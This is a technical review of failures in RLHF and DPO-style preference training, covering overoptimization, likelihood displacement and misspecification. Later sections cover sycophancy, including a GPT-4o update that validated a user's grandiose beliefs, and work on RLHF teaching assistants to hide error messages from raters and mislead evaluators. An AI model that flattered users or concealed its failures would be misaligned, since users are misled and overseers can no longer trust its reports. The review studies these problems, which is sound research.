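Huang and colleagues ask whether overoptimization comes from too little information or from a bad algorithm, and give an example in which both matter. The reference model gives a mediocre answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One of these is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, as are all the remaining answers. About 13% of the time, neither rare answer appears in the data. The reward model may then confuse the two, and no algorithm could determine which is better.

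An algorithm can still choose the mediocre answer. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a DPO policy based on the confused reward gives the worthless rare answer 69% of the time, while the χPO policy gives it about 0.05% of the time. Raising $\beta$ to 0.1 could also fix DPO in this simple case, reducing its loss relative to the mediocre answer to 0.01. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to prove that no value of $\beta$ works for DPO.

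On their account, the data limit how good a policy anyone can learn, but if an algorithm does worse than a policy that the data cover well, the algorithm is at fault. This division depends on the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that if preferences can be cyclic, an algorithm may remain a fixed distance from the best solution however many comparisons it has, even when the data cover that solution well.

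### Tests of chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summarization task, using a language model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged each model's summaries against a baseline. The table gives the win rates, averaged over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
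| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO collapsed when Huang and colleagues weakened the penalty, and χPO did not. But the same $\beta$ restrains χPO more strongly, and χPO stayed closer to the reference model throughout. At their best settings, the two methods differ by only 0.7 points, well within the error. χPO also lost 8.5 points between one and four passes at $\beta = 0.05$, so it reduced the decline without eliminating it. The results suggest that χPO is harder to misuse, but they don't establish that it produces better models.

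*Correlated Proxies* gives separate support for the chi-squared divergence. Its main theorem assumes that the proxy and true rewards have correlation $r$ on the reference model's answers. It guarantees that the true reward improves only when the proxy reward rises by more than $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ standard deviations. For a correlation of 0.9 and the change in probability from 0.001 to 0.5, this threshold is 6.9 standard deviations. In the RLHF experiment, the best chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 16.94, against 16.81 for the best KL penalty. This gap is smaller than the variation between the KL runs, although the chi-squared runs varied less.

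χPO did worse in a larger test. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, compared many methods, including their own rival method, on models with 8 billion parameters. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Source of the comparisons | Initial model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing HelpSteer2 data | 8.0% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Existing UltraFeedback data | 4.8% | 22.5% | 13.2% |
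| Initial model's answers to HelpSteer2 prompts | 33.4% | 40.9% | 42.1% |
| Initial model's answers to UltraFeedback prompts | 33.4% | 44.2% | 44.3% |

χPO did about as well as DPO when the comparisons came from the initial model, as its theorem assumes, and much worse when they came from other models. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that the assumption matters. With comparisons from elsewhere, they construct a case with three answers in which DPO loses more than 0.15 with a probability of at least 10%, however many comparisons there are. χPO has the same problem for any $\beta$ up to 1/3. As in the four-answer instance of Zhu and colleagues, one unlucky comparison does the damage. Staying close to the initial model doesn't help if that model often gives the bad answer.

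But the broken assumption doesn't fully explain the results. Huang and colleagues' own experiment also violated it, because they trained a Pythia model on the summarization comparisons, which date from 2020, before that model existed. χPO may have done poorly on existing data because it was too cautious. Rashidinejad and Tian warn that penalties for drifting can keep a model from learning good answers that the data cover well but the initial model rarely gives.

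The theorem of Huang and colleagues later explained overoptimization in models trained on their own answers, under the generous assumption that the policy class contains the required optimum. It correctly implies the direction of the effect and rules out large losses relative to well-covered policies. It does not apply to models trained on answers from other sources, which is a common practice.

### Pessimism matters more than the divergence

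The choice of KL may not be why the penalty failed. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, keep the KL penalty but first subtract a margin for uncertainty from each fitted reward, much as Zhu and colleagues do in their pessimistic algorithm. Their guarantee depends only on single-policy coverage. Halving the loss requires about twice as many comparisons, whereas the bound of Huang and colleagues requires four times as many. However, the two results are not directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the reward when they measure the loss. They also prove that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable with KL. With divergences that curve more strongly, such as chi-squared, that dependence disappears under this measure of loss, even without the margin.

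This result agrees with the experiment in which a pessimistic reward model made the KL penalty unnecessary. In both cases, lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers prevented the overoptimization that developers had expected the KL penalty to prevent. A chi-squared penalty has a similar effect without a separate estimate of uncertainty, as long as the reference model's probabilities indicate which answers the data cover.

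Pessimism cannot fix every error caused by poor coverage. Rashidinejad and Tian describe a second problem, in which the initial model is already the best available, but its good answer appears in few comparisons and is rejected in one of them by chance. Training then steers the model away from that answer. In their example, DPO and χPO lose more than 0.1 with a probability of at least 10%. The pessimistic part of their own method does worse, losing more than 0.2, because it also penalizes answers that the data rarely include. They therefore add a step that gradually changes the labels of rarely tested pairs, so that the model keeps its original preferences on those pairs.

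## Failures that follow from the DPO loss

The general theorems on overoptimization concern rewards whose errors nobody can specify in advance. DPO is easier to analyze because its loss is a known formula, so theorists can work out what minimizing it leads to. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues published the method in May 2023, and the first important warning about it came five months later.

### Unanimous raters and an infinite gap

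In October 2023, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They asked what DPO does when one answer is always preferred to another.

Let $p$ be the share of raters who pick answer $A$ over answer $B$. Let $g = h(A) - h(B)$ be the log-ratio gap, which measures how much further tuning has raised $A$'s log-probability than $B$'s. The DPO loss is lowest when the share that the model predicts, $\sigma(\beta g)$, equals $p$. Solving for the gap gives

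$$g = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

As $p$ approaches 1, the gap grows without limit. Because $A$'s probability cannot exceed 1, an infinite gap means that $B$'s probability is zero. Making $\beta$ ten times larger divides every finite gap by ten but leaves an infinite gap infinite, so the KL penalty has no effect on the optimum when raters are unanimous.

Unanimity is common when few raters judge each pair. If 80% of all raters would prefer $A$ and three of them judge the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three pick $A$. If only one rater judges each pair, every pair is unanimous, and in the 20% of cases where the rater picks $B$, the exact optimum would rule out the better answer.

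RLHF has the same problem in theory, since a reward model that fits unanimous choices exactly would also need an infinite reward gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids the problem in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which then underfits. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it lacks this accidental protection.

Their alternative is identity preference optimization (IPO). Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO in effect maximize the log-odds of winning a comparison. Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a win rate from 99% to 99.6% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 73%. IPO maximizes the win rate itself, which cannot exceed 1. It keeps the KL penalty, unlike the chi-squared methods. For each comparison, the loss is

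$$\Big(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the penalty weight and plays the role of $\beta$. If raters are unanimous, the loss is lowest at a gap of $1/(2\tau)$, which is 5 when the weight is 0.1. If a share $p$ picks $A$, the best gap is $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$. The table compares the gaps at which the two methods stop, for a prompt with two answers.

| Raters who pick $A$ | DPO, weight 0.1 | DPO, weight 1 | IPO, weight 0.1 | IPO, weight 1 |
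|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 5 | 0.5 |

A gap of 5 is still large. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and raters always pick $A$, IPO with a weight of 0.1 gives $A$ 99.3% of the time. A developer who wants more restraint can raise the weight to 1, which lowers the figure to 62%, whereas DPO gives $A$ 100% of the time at any weight.

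Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked this by training small policies on three possible answers, one of which beat both others. Policies trained with DPO ended up always choosing that answer at every penalty weight, while those trained with IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as the weight rose. They left tests on language models to future work.

### Whether IPO escaped overoptimization

In June 2024, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia language models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ for each method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the data set.

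All three methods overoptimized. As the models drifted further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter models drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately.

IPO drifted less than the other two at the same $\beta$ and was less prone to overoptimization. At 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no overoptimization, but the smaller IPO models did decline. IPO's advantage is more impressive than it looks, because Rafailov and colleagues used a less cautious version of the loss, with a target gap of $1/\beta$, twice the original. At $\beta = 0.1$, that target is 10 instead of 5.

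The results for SLiC suggest that the infinite gap is only part of the explanation. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the gap reaches $1/\beta$ and stays there as the gap widens. If the infinite gap were the main problem, SLiC should have behaved like IPO, but it behaved like DPO. One difference between SLiC and IPO is that the IPO loss rises again when the gap overshoots its target.

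The exact optimum also describes these training runs poorly. When labels are unanimous, $\beta$ makes no difference to DPO at the optimum, but in the experiments a larger $\beta$ clearly reduced the drift. One pass through the data evidently leaves the model well short of the optimum. More passes should bring it closer, which fits Huang and colleagues' χPO experiment, where DPO's win rate fell with repeated passes.

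Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues correctly implied that DPO would drift further than IPO, eight months before Rafailov and colleagues measured the drift. Their argument depends on how many pairs are unanimous, which a developer could have counted before training, and on how close training comes to the optimum, which nobody could have known in advance. It does not show that a model that drifts further gives worse answers.

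Developers also get little warning of these failures during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model's win rate had almost no relation to its training loss or to how accurately its implied reward ranked pairs of answers.

### A loss that fixes only a ratio

IPO limits the gap between two answers, but its loss doesn't control the probability of either one. By March 2024, Jiang, Huang and Wei had pointed out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that multiplying both answers' probabilities by the same number leaves the DPO loss unchanged. They made the same objection to IPO. The table gives an invented example with two compared answers and a third that is not in the data.

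| Model | $A$ | $B$ | Unseen $C$ | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| First tuned model | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Second tuned model | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.91 | 1.82 |

Both tuned models make $A$ four times as likely as $B$, so they have the same DPO loss and the same IPO loss. The second has drifted about ten times as far and nearly always gives an answer that no rater has seen.

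Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that if the comparisons constrain the policy too little, as can happen when labels conflict, infinitely many policies minimize the loss while assigning probability to answers outside the data. They also trained a small recurrent network on a single comparison between two sequences. With each of DPO, IPO and SLiC, both sequences became less likely, and some sequences absent from the data gained substantial probability.

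The proof shows that bad minima exist, but whether training reaches one depends on the model and on gradient descent. Theorists did not explain this dependence until the following autumn.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

In likelihood displacement, the probability of the preferred answer falls during training even though the loss improves. The probability of the rejected answer falls faster, so the gap still widens.

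Researchers observed the effect before theorists derived it, or at the same time. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier reports, including one by Pal and colleagues from February 2024 and one by Tajwar and colleagues from April. It also lists Pal and colleagues among those who had analysed the effect mathematically in simple settings, such as linear models or answers that differ by a single token. The first derivation therefore appeared together with one of the first observations. Razin and colleagues published their more general theorem in October 2024.

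Razin and colleagues found that DPO can make the preferred answer less likely even when a model is trained on one prompt at a time, with answers of a single token. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained. The effect also appeared without the supervised training that precedes DPO, and with IPO in place of DPO. The experiments ruled out limited model capacity, long answers, large data sets and supervised training as necessary causes, all of which earlier work had proposed.

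Their theorem explains this with the geometry of the model's last layer. A language model stores a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$. It scores the token by the inner product of $W_z$ with another vector that summarizes the text so far. For a preferred token $A$ and a rejected token $B$, the log-probability of $A$ falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger this sum is:

$$\langle W_A, W_B\rangle + \sum_{z \ne A,B} \pi(z)\,\langle W_z,\; W_A - W_B\rangle .$$

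The first term is large when the two tokens have similar vectors. The second is large when the vectors of other likely tokens point in the direction $W_A - W_B$, and these tokens also gain the most.

A one-dimensional example shows how training can make the opposite answer more likely. Suppose "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1 on a scale from negative to positive. "No" is more positive than "Never", so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes its summary of the text in the positive direction. If the model starts with "No" at 85%, "Never" at 5% and "Yes" at 10%, a push of one unit multiplies these probabilities by $e^{-1}$, $e^{-2}$ and $e^{1}$ before they are rescaled to add up to one. "No" falls to 53%, "Never" falls to 1% and "Yes" rises to 46%. The loss still improves, because "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times.

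For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score that developers can compute before training, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). The model produces a hidden vector at each token of an answer. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and the rejected answer, CHES is $\langle s_A, s_B\rangle - \langle s_A, s_A\rangle$. A pair with a higher score should cause more displacement. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as freely adjustable and considers one comparison at a time. It also replaces some varying coefficients with 1, because they were mostly positive when measured.

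Despite these shortcuts, the score predicted which comparisons would make preferred answers less likely. Razin and colleagues sorted the UltraFeedback data by CHES score, took groups of 512 comparisons from five points in the ranking, and trained models on each group separately. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Sorting by edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had suggested, did not identify the harmful groups.

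The theorem explains displacement after the fact in models that had already been trained. The score comes close to a forecast for DPO runs planned after October 2024, because its derivation is public, it implies a direction, it takes only one pass through the data to compute, and it could have ranked the groups wrongly. But it has no threshold for how much displacement is too much, and it doesn't identify which answers will gain probability, which Razin and colleagues say is hard to describe in general.

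### Training toward refusals made models refuse less

Displacement is often harmless. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates rose at first while the preferred answers lost probability. They note that the reference model has usually just been trained to imitate these answers, so almost any change to the model makes them less likely. The lost probability may go to equally good answers.

Razin and colleagues found a case where it did not. They tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most dangerous requests, to refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled the answers, and refusals counted as better. If both answers were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. The training was meant only to increase refusals, not to keep the models helpful.

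After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts held back from training.

In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. The models were therefore learning to prefer one refusal to a very similar one, as in the experiment with "No" and "Never". Probability moved to answers that complied. Pairs with two refusals had higher CHES scores than pairs with one refusal and one answer that complied. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate. Adding a term that directly rewards imitation of the preferred answer also raised it, but by less.

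The remedy would require a developer to discard at least 85% of the preference pairs. It worked when up to 15% were kept, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. Training on preferences between clearly different answers may be a better solution. When Razin and colleagues used answers from a variety of models, labelled by human raters, neither displacement nor the loss of refusals occurred.

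This failure and the theorem that explains it appeared in the same paper, so the theorem counts here too as an after-the-fact explanation, not a prediction.

### When the model cannot express the true reward

DPO's equivalence to RLHF assumes that the model can represent any set of answer probabilities. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee dropped that assumption in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (October 2025).

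Every policy implies a reward, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's. A model with limited parameters can therefore imply only some rewards. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO finds the implied reward closest to the true one, where distance is the error in predicted choices, weighted by how often raters compared each pair. If the model can't express the true reward, DPO loses accuracy on rarely compared pairs in order to fit the common ones. Otherwise, the error is zero for every pair and the weights don't matter.

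In their example there are three answers. $A$ has a true reward of 3, $B$ of 2 and $C$ of 1. The reference model gives each a third of the time, for an average reward of 2. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$:

$$\pi(A) \propto e^{-\theta}, \qquad \pi(B) \propto e^{\theta}, \qquad \pi(C) \propto 1.$$

Raising $\theta$ makes $B$ more likely and $A$ less likely. Suppose almost all the comparisons are between $B$ and $C$, raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the number of comparisons is unlimited. Raters prefer $B$ to $C$ by a reward gap of 1, and the policy's implied gap is $\beta\theta$, so DPO sets $\theta = 1/\beta$. Fitting this correct preference reduces the probability of $A$, the best answer. The table gives the results at $\beta = 1$.

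| Training | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between $B$ and $C$ | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between $A$ and $B$ | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 2.42 |

DPO lowers the average reward once raters compare $B$ with $C$ just four times as often as they compare each of the other pairs. RLHF avoids this problem because it scores a policy by the average reward of its answers, and once the reward is known, the frequency of comparisons doesn't matter.

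This is a strong result as a construction because only one of the five shared assumptions, realizability, fails. The data are perfect, the optimization is exact, and the reference model covers every answer. The result also shows more than displacement, because the best answer loses probability while a worse one gains it.

The evidence from trained models is much weaker. Gopalan and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and tested them on other benchmarks. DPO lowered Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by about 8%. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's overall score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, from 25.4% to 27.1%, but lowered its history score from 38.1% to 32.6%. Their corrected method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable term to the implied reward of each training answer and improved all of these scores.

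These declines could have other causes, such as a mismatch between the training data and the tests. Nobody has measured how closely an 8-billion-parameter model can approximate the true reward. IPO, which does not remove the misspecification, lowered Qwen's score by as much as DPO did but slightly raised Llama's history score. The theorem shows that unbalanced comparisons can cause failures if the model is too limited to express the true reward. A developer can count how often each kind of pair occurs, but can't check whether the model is that limited.

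### RLHF and DPO with limited models

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, first posted in May 2025) compares the two methods more broadly. It assumes unlimited data and exact optimization, and subtracts the KL penalty when measuring performance.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the language model express the best policy? | Result |
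|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF at least as good, sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO at least as good, sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both have the same limits; otherwise either can win |

They argue that the second row is more realistic than the third. A policy trained with DPO has to learn a more complicated function than a reward model does, because it has to choose each token according to how the rest of the answer is likely to turn out, while a reward model only has to score finished answers. Collecting fresh comparisons during training does not necessarily close the gap.

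A second result shows that, with limited data, DPO can have a larger error than reward learning when only $k$ of $d$ features matter to the reward. In a task constructed for the proof, reward learning can exploit this sparsity, and its mean squared error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. If 10 of 4,096 features matter and the constants are set to 1, the error with 5,000 comparisons is at most 0.13 for reward learning and at least 0.82 for DPO. With 50,000 comparisons, these bounds are 0.04 and 0.08. Beyond about 200,000 comparisons, DPO's lower bound is below reward learning's upper bound, so the theorem no longer shows that DPO has the larger error.

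Shi and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another network as the true reward. RLHF did better when they weakened the language model by freezing half of its layers, and DPO did better when they instead weakened the reward model by freezing most of it. These tests could have contradicted the predictions, which makes them better evidence than the existing studies they also cite in support. In those studies RLHF sometimes beats DPO and sometimes loses to it, and some row of the table fits either result unless someone independently measures the limits of both the language model and the reward model.

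The theory came after the comparisons from 2024 in which DPO trailed RLHF, and it explains those results only where there is separate evidence that the reward model was good.

### Repeated rounds of sampling

Developers often repeat preference training, using the latest model to write answers for the next round of comparisons. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, February 2026) analyses this loop, mainly for IPO. Let $\lambda$ be the share of answers that come from the latest model, with the rest from a fixed source. Let $\alpha$ measure how closely the reference model follows the latest model, from 0 if it stays fixed to 1 if developers replace it every round.

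One danger is oscillation. Suppose there are three answers and raters' preferences form a cycle, so that each answer beats the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$. An even mixture is then a natural compromise. With IPO's penalty weight written as $\tau$, the model never settles on that mixture if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2} > 1 .$$

For example, suppose each answer beats the next 70% of the time, so $a = 0.2$, and $\tau = 0.1$. With a fixed reference and only fresh answers, the left side is 1.33 and the model keeps cycling. Taking half the answers from the fixed source reduces the left side to 0.33, and a model that starts near the even mixture returns to it. If the reference also follows the latest model closely, with $\alpha = 0.9$, the left side rises to 1.14 and the model cycles again.

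The other danger is collapse onto a single answer. If raters rank the answers consistently and the reference is always the latest model, each round adds to the top answer's advantage until the model gives nothing else. A partly fixed reference prevents complete collapse but can still leave the model close to it. Always giving the raters' favourite answer is optimal under Zhu and colleagues' definition of suboptimality, but collapse is a problem for a developer who wants variety or doubts that the favourite is best.

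Chen and colleagues tested both results in simulations, without training a language model. They built 118 cyclic and 4,924 consistent sets of preferences over four answers from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rate answers on several qualities. Oscillation and collapse both increased as predicted, and Chen and colleagues report similar behaviour for DPO. But they compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, which creates cycles that real raters might not produce.

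Both results are warnings that apply only under certain conditions. The conditions on $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are easier to check than most because developers set these values themselves. Developers would still need to know whether their raters' preferences are cyclic, and whether a language model with shared parameters behaves like a list of independent answer probabilities.

### Dates and grades

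| Failure | Theory | Evidence in trained language models | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO drifts too far when raters are unanimous | October 2023 | June 2024, in part | Conditional warning |
| Preferred answers lose probability | February 2024 in simple settings; October 2024 more generally | February 2024 | Later explanation; close to a forecast for later runs that use CHES |
| Training toward refusals reduces them | October 2024 | October 2024, in the same paper | Later explanation |
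| DPO does worse than RLHF when the language model is too limited | May 2025 | Comparisons from 2024; controlled tests in 2025 | Later explanation if the reward model is known to be good, otherwise no bearing |
| Perfect data lower the average reward | October 2025 | None that isolates the cause | Conditional warning |
| Repeated rounds oscillate or collapse | February 2026 | Simulations only | Conditional warning |

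The first row is the best example of theory serving as an early warning. A developer who read Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues in October 2023 could have switched to IPO with almost no extra work, and experiments from the following June suggest that the switch would have helped a 6.9-billion-parameter model. A 1-billion-parameter model would still have overoptimized. Switching would not have protected either model from displacement, which Razin and colleagues also produced with IPO.

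The CHES score came too late to predict displacement, but it is more useful to a developer because it identifies which comparisons to remove. Fewer developers now have a use for it, though, if Timbers is right that DPO has largely disappeared from the leading recipes.

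## Sycophancy: when the raters' preferences are themselves the error

DPO's failures stem from its loss, so a developer can avoid many of them by changing the loss or dropping some of the pairs. Sycophancy can arise even if every step of training works as designed, because the raters may prefer the wrong answer. The theorems on regret and sample complexity include that preference in the true reward, so they cannot be used to detect the failure. A theory of sycophancy has to separate what raters choose from what is true.

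### What researchers have observed

Perez, Ringer and colleagues published an early measurement of sycophancy in December 2022. They used multiple-choice questions in which users first described their own views, for example on politics or philosophy, and tested whether the model gave the answer that such a user would like. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), they found that large pre-trained models already agreed with users, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. Other early results conflicted. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger pre-trained PaLM models and more of it after further training, while the blogger nostalgebraist found little or none in OpenAI's pre-trained models.

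*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks. The assistants commented more favourably on a poem, argument or mathematical solution if the user claimed to like it, and less favourably if the user claimed to dislike it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer, even if the user claimed to be very unsure of it. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

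Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data to find out whether raters had rewarded such behaviour. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and a logistic regression predicted the rater's choice from these features. The regression was correct on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

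Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers made an earlier model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repeated mistakes both increased. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage began.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and wrote a persuasive sycophantic answer to each. The reward model scored this answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

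On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing it on 28 April. The model would validate almost anything. It told a user who felt like both "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful". According to OpenAI's own account, which Lambert summarizes in *Lecture 9*, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this reward overpowered the main ones during reinforcement learning. The new model did well on offline benchmarks, and users in A/B tests preferred it. Expert testers thought it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked the release.

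Research has since turned to how sycophancy affects users. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) cites a study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, who concluded that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act for the good of others and more dependent on the AI. These harms occur after training, so theorems about training don't cover them, but they are a reason to doubt that users' ratings will correct sycophancy.

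### How much of it comes from preference training

Yao and colleagues explain much of the disagreement between the early results by distinguishing two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at successive stages of training. The first behaviour is deferring to a claim included in the prompt alongside the question. Every pre-trained model already did this, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. The second is giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Pre-trained models mostly kept their answers after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and gave up very few of those they held most firmly. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones.

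Even this second behaviour, capitulation, does not always come from preference optimization. In the Tülu 3 family, supervised training on example answers produced the worst capitulation, and DPO then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, capitulation increased at every training stage.

A low rate of changed answers can also mislead, because an answer changes only if the user's claim shifts the model by more than the lead of its first choice. Later training made that lead 2 to 20 times as large, so models changed fewer answers in response to a single prompt while giving the user's claim no less weight. The larger lead also makes their wrong answers harder to correct.

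*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that models can become sycophantic without biased raters. In OLMo 3, sycophancy emerged at the DPO stage. The paper's experiments indicate that a model can pick it up from a teacher model through comparisons on neutral subjects. Training with six other losses that use preferred and rejected answers, including IPO, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspect comparisons had little effect on sycophancy, although the same method worked well against other unwanted behaviours.

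### Cotra's prediction

Ajeya Cotra described the danger in the September 2021 essay *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. As Sharma and colleagues summarize the argument, training on human judgements is liable to exploit them and produce answers that appeal to raters but are flawed or wrong. Sharma and colleagues take the word "sycophancy" partly from Cotra.

The essay contains no theorem, so the four grades don't strictly apply. It came 15 months before the results of Perez and colleagues and got the direction right. It gave no quantity that a developer could measure, so a theorem with the same content would count as a conditional warning. The first measurements supported its forecast of the behaviour better than its account of the cause, because Perez and colleagues found that models agreed with users as much before RLHF as after it. The preference data that Sharma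 and colleagues analysed, and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, fit Cotra's account of the cause much better.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

In February 2024, Lang, Foote and colleagues proved a result about a related problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, where raters cannot see everything that a model did. Such a rater forms a belief about the hidden part and judges by the average reward under that belief. They assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for these believed rewards, that comparisons are unlimited and that the optimization is exact.

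In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose the installation works 60% of the time. A success is worth 1, a failure with a visible error −1, and a failure with a hidden error −1.5, because it is harder to repair. Not trying is worth 0. An empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. The rater thinks there is a 20% chance that it means a hidden failure, and so values an empty log at 0.2 × −1.5 = −0.3.

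| What the assistant does | True average reward | Average reward in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows errors | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tries and hides errors | 0 | 0.48 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.30 |

RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide its errors, and would stop doing so only if raters believed the chance of a hidden failure was above two thirds.

The general theorem covers cases where neither the policy that RLHF finds nor the truly best policy is optimal by the other's standard. Compared with the best policy, the RLHF policy must then do at least one of two things. It leads raters to overestimate its performance more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or it gives up some real performance so that raters underestimate it less, which they call overjustification. An assistant overjustifies, for example, when it prints a long log nobody wants to prove that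 it did the work.

The proof starts from the fact that the RLHF policy looks better to raters than the best policy does but is truly worse. Its apparent reward minus its true reward is therefore larger than the best policy's. That difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so either the first has grown or the second has shrunk. The theorem describes what a bad policy will look like if the raters' limited view is to blame, but it does not show that RLHF will find such a policy.

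Seven months later, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured something very similar. The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. In the first task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge whether the choice was right. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers knew the right answers in both tasks.

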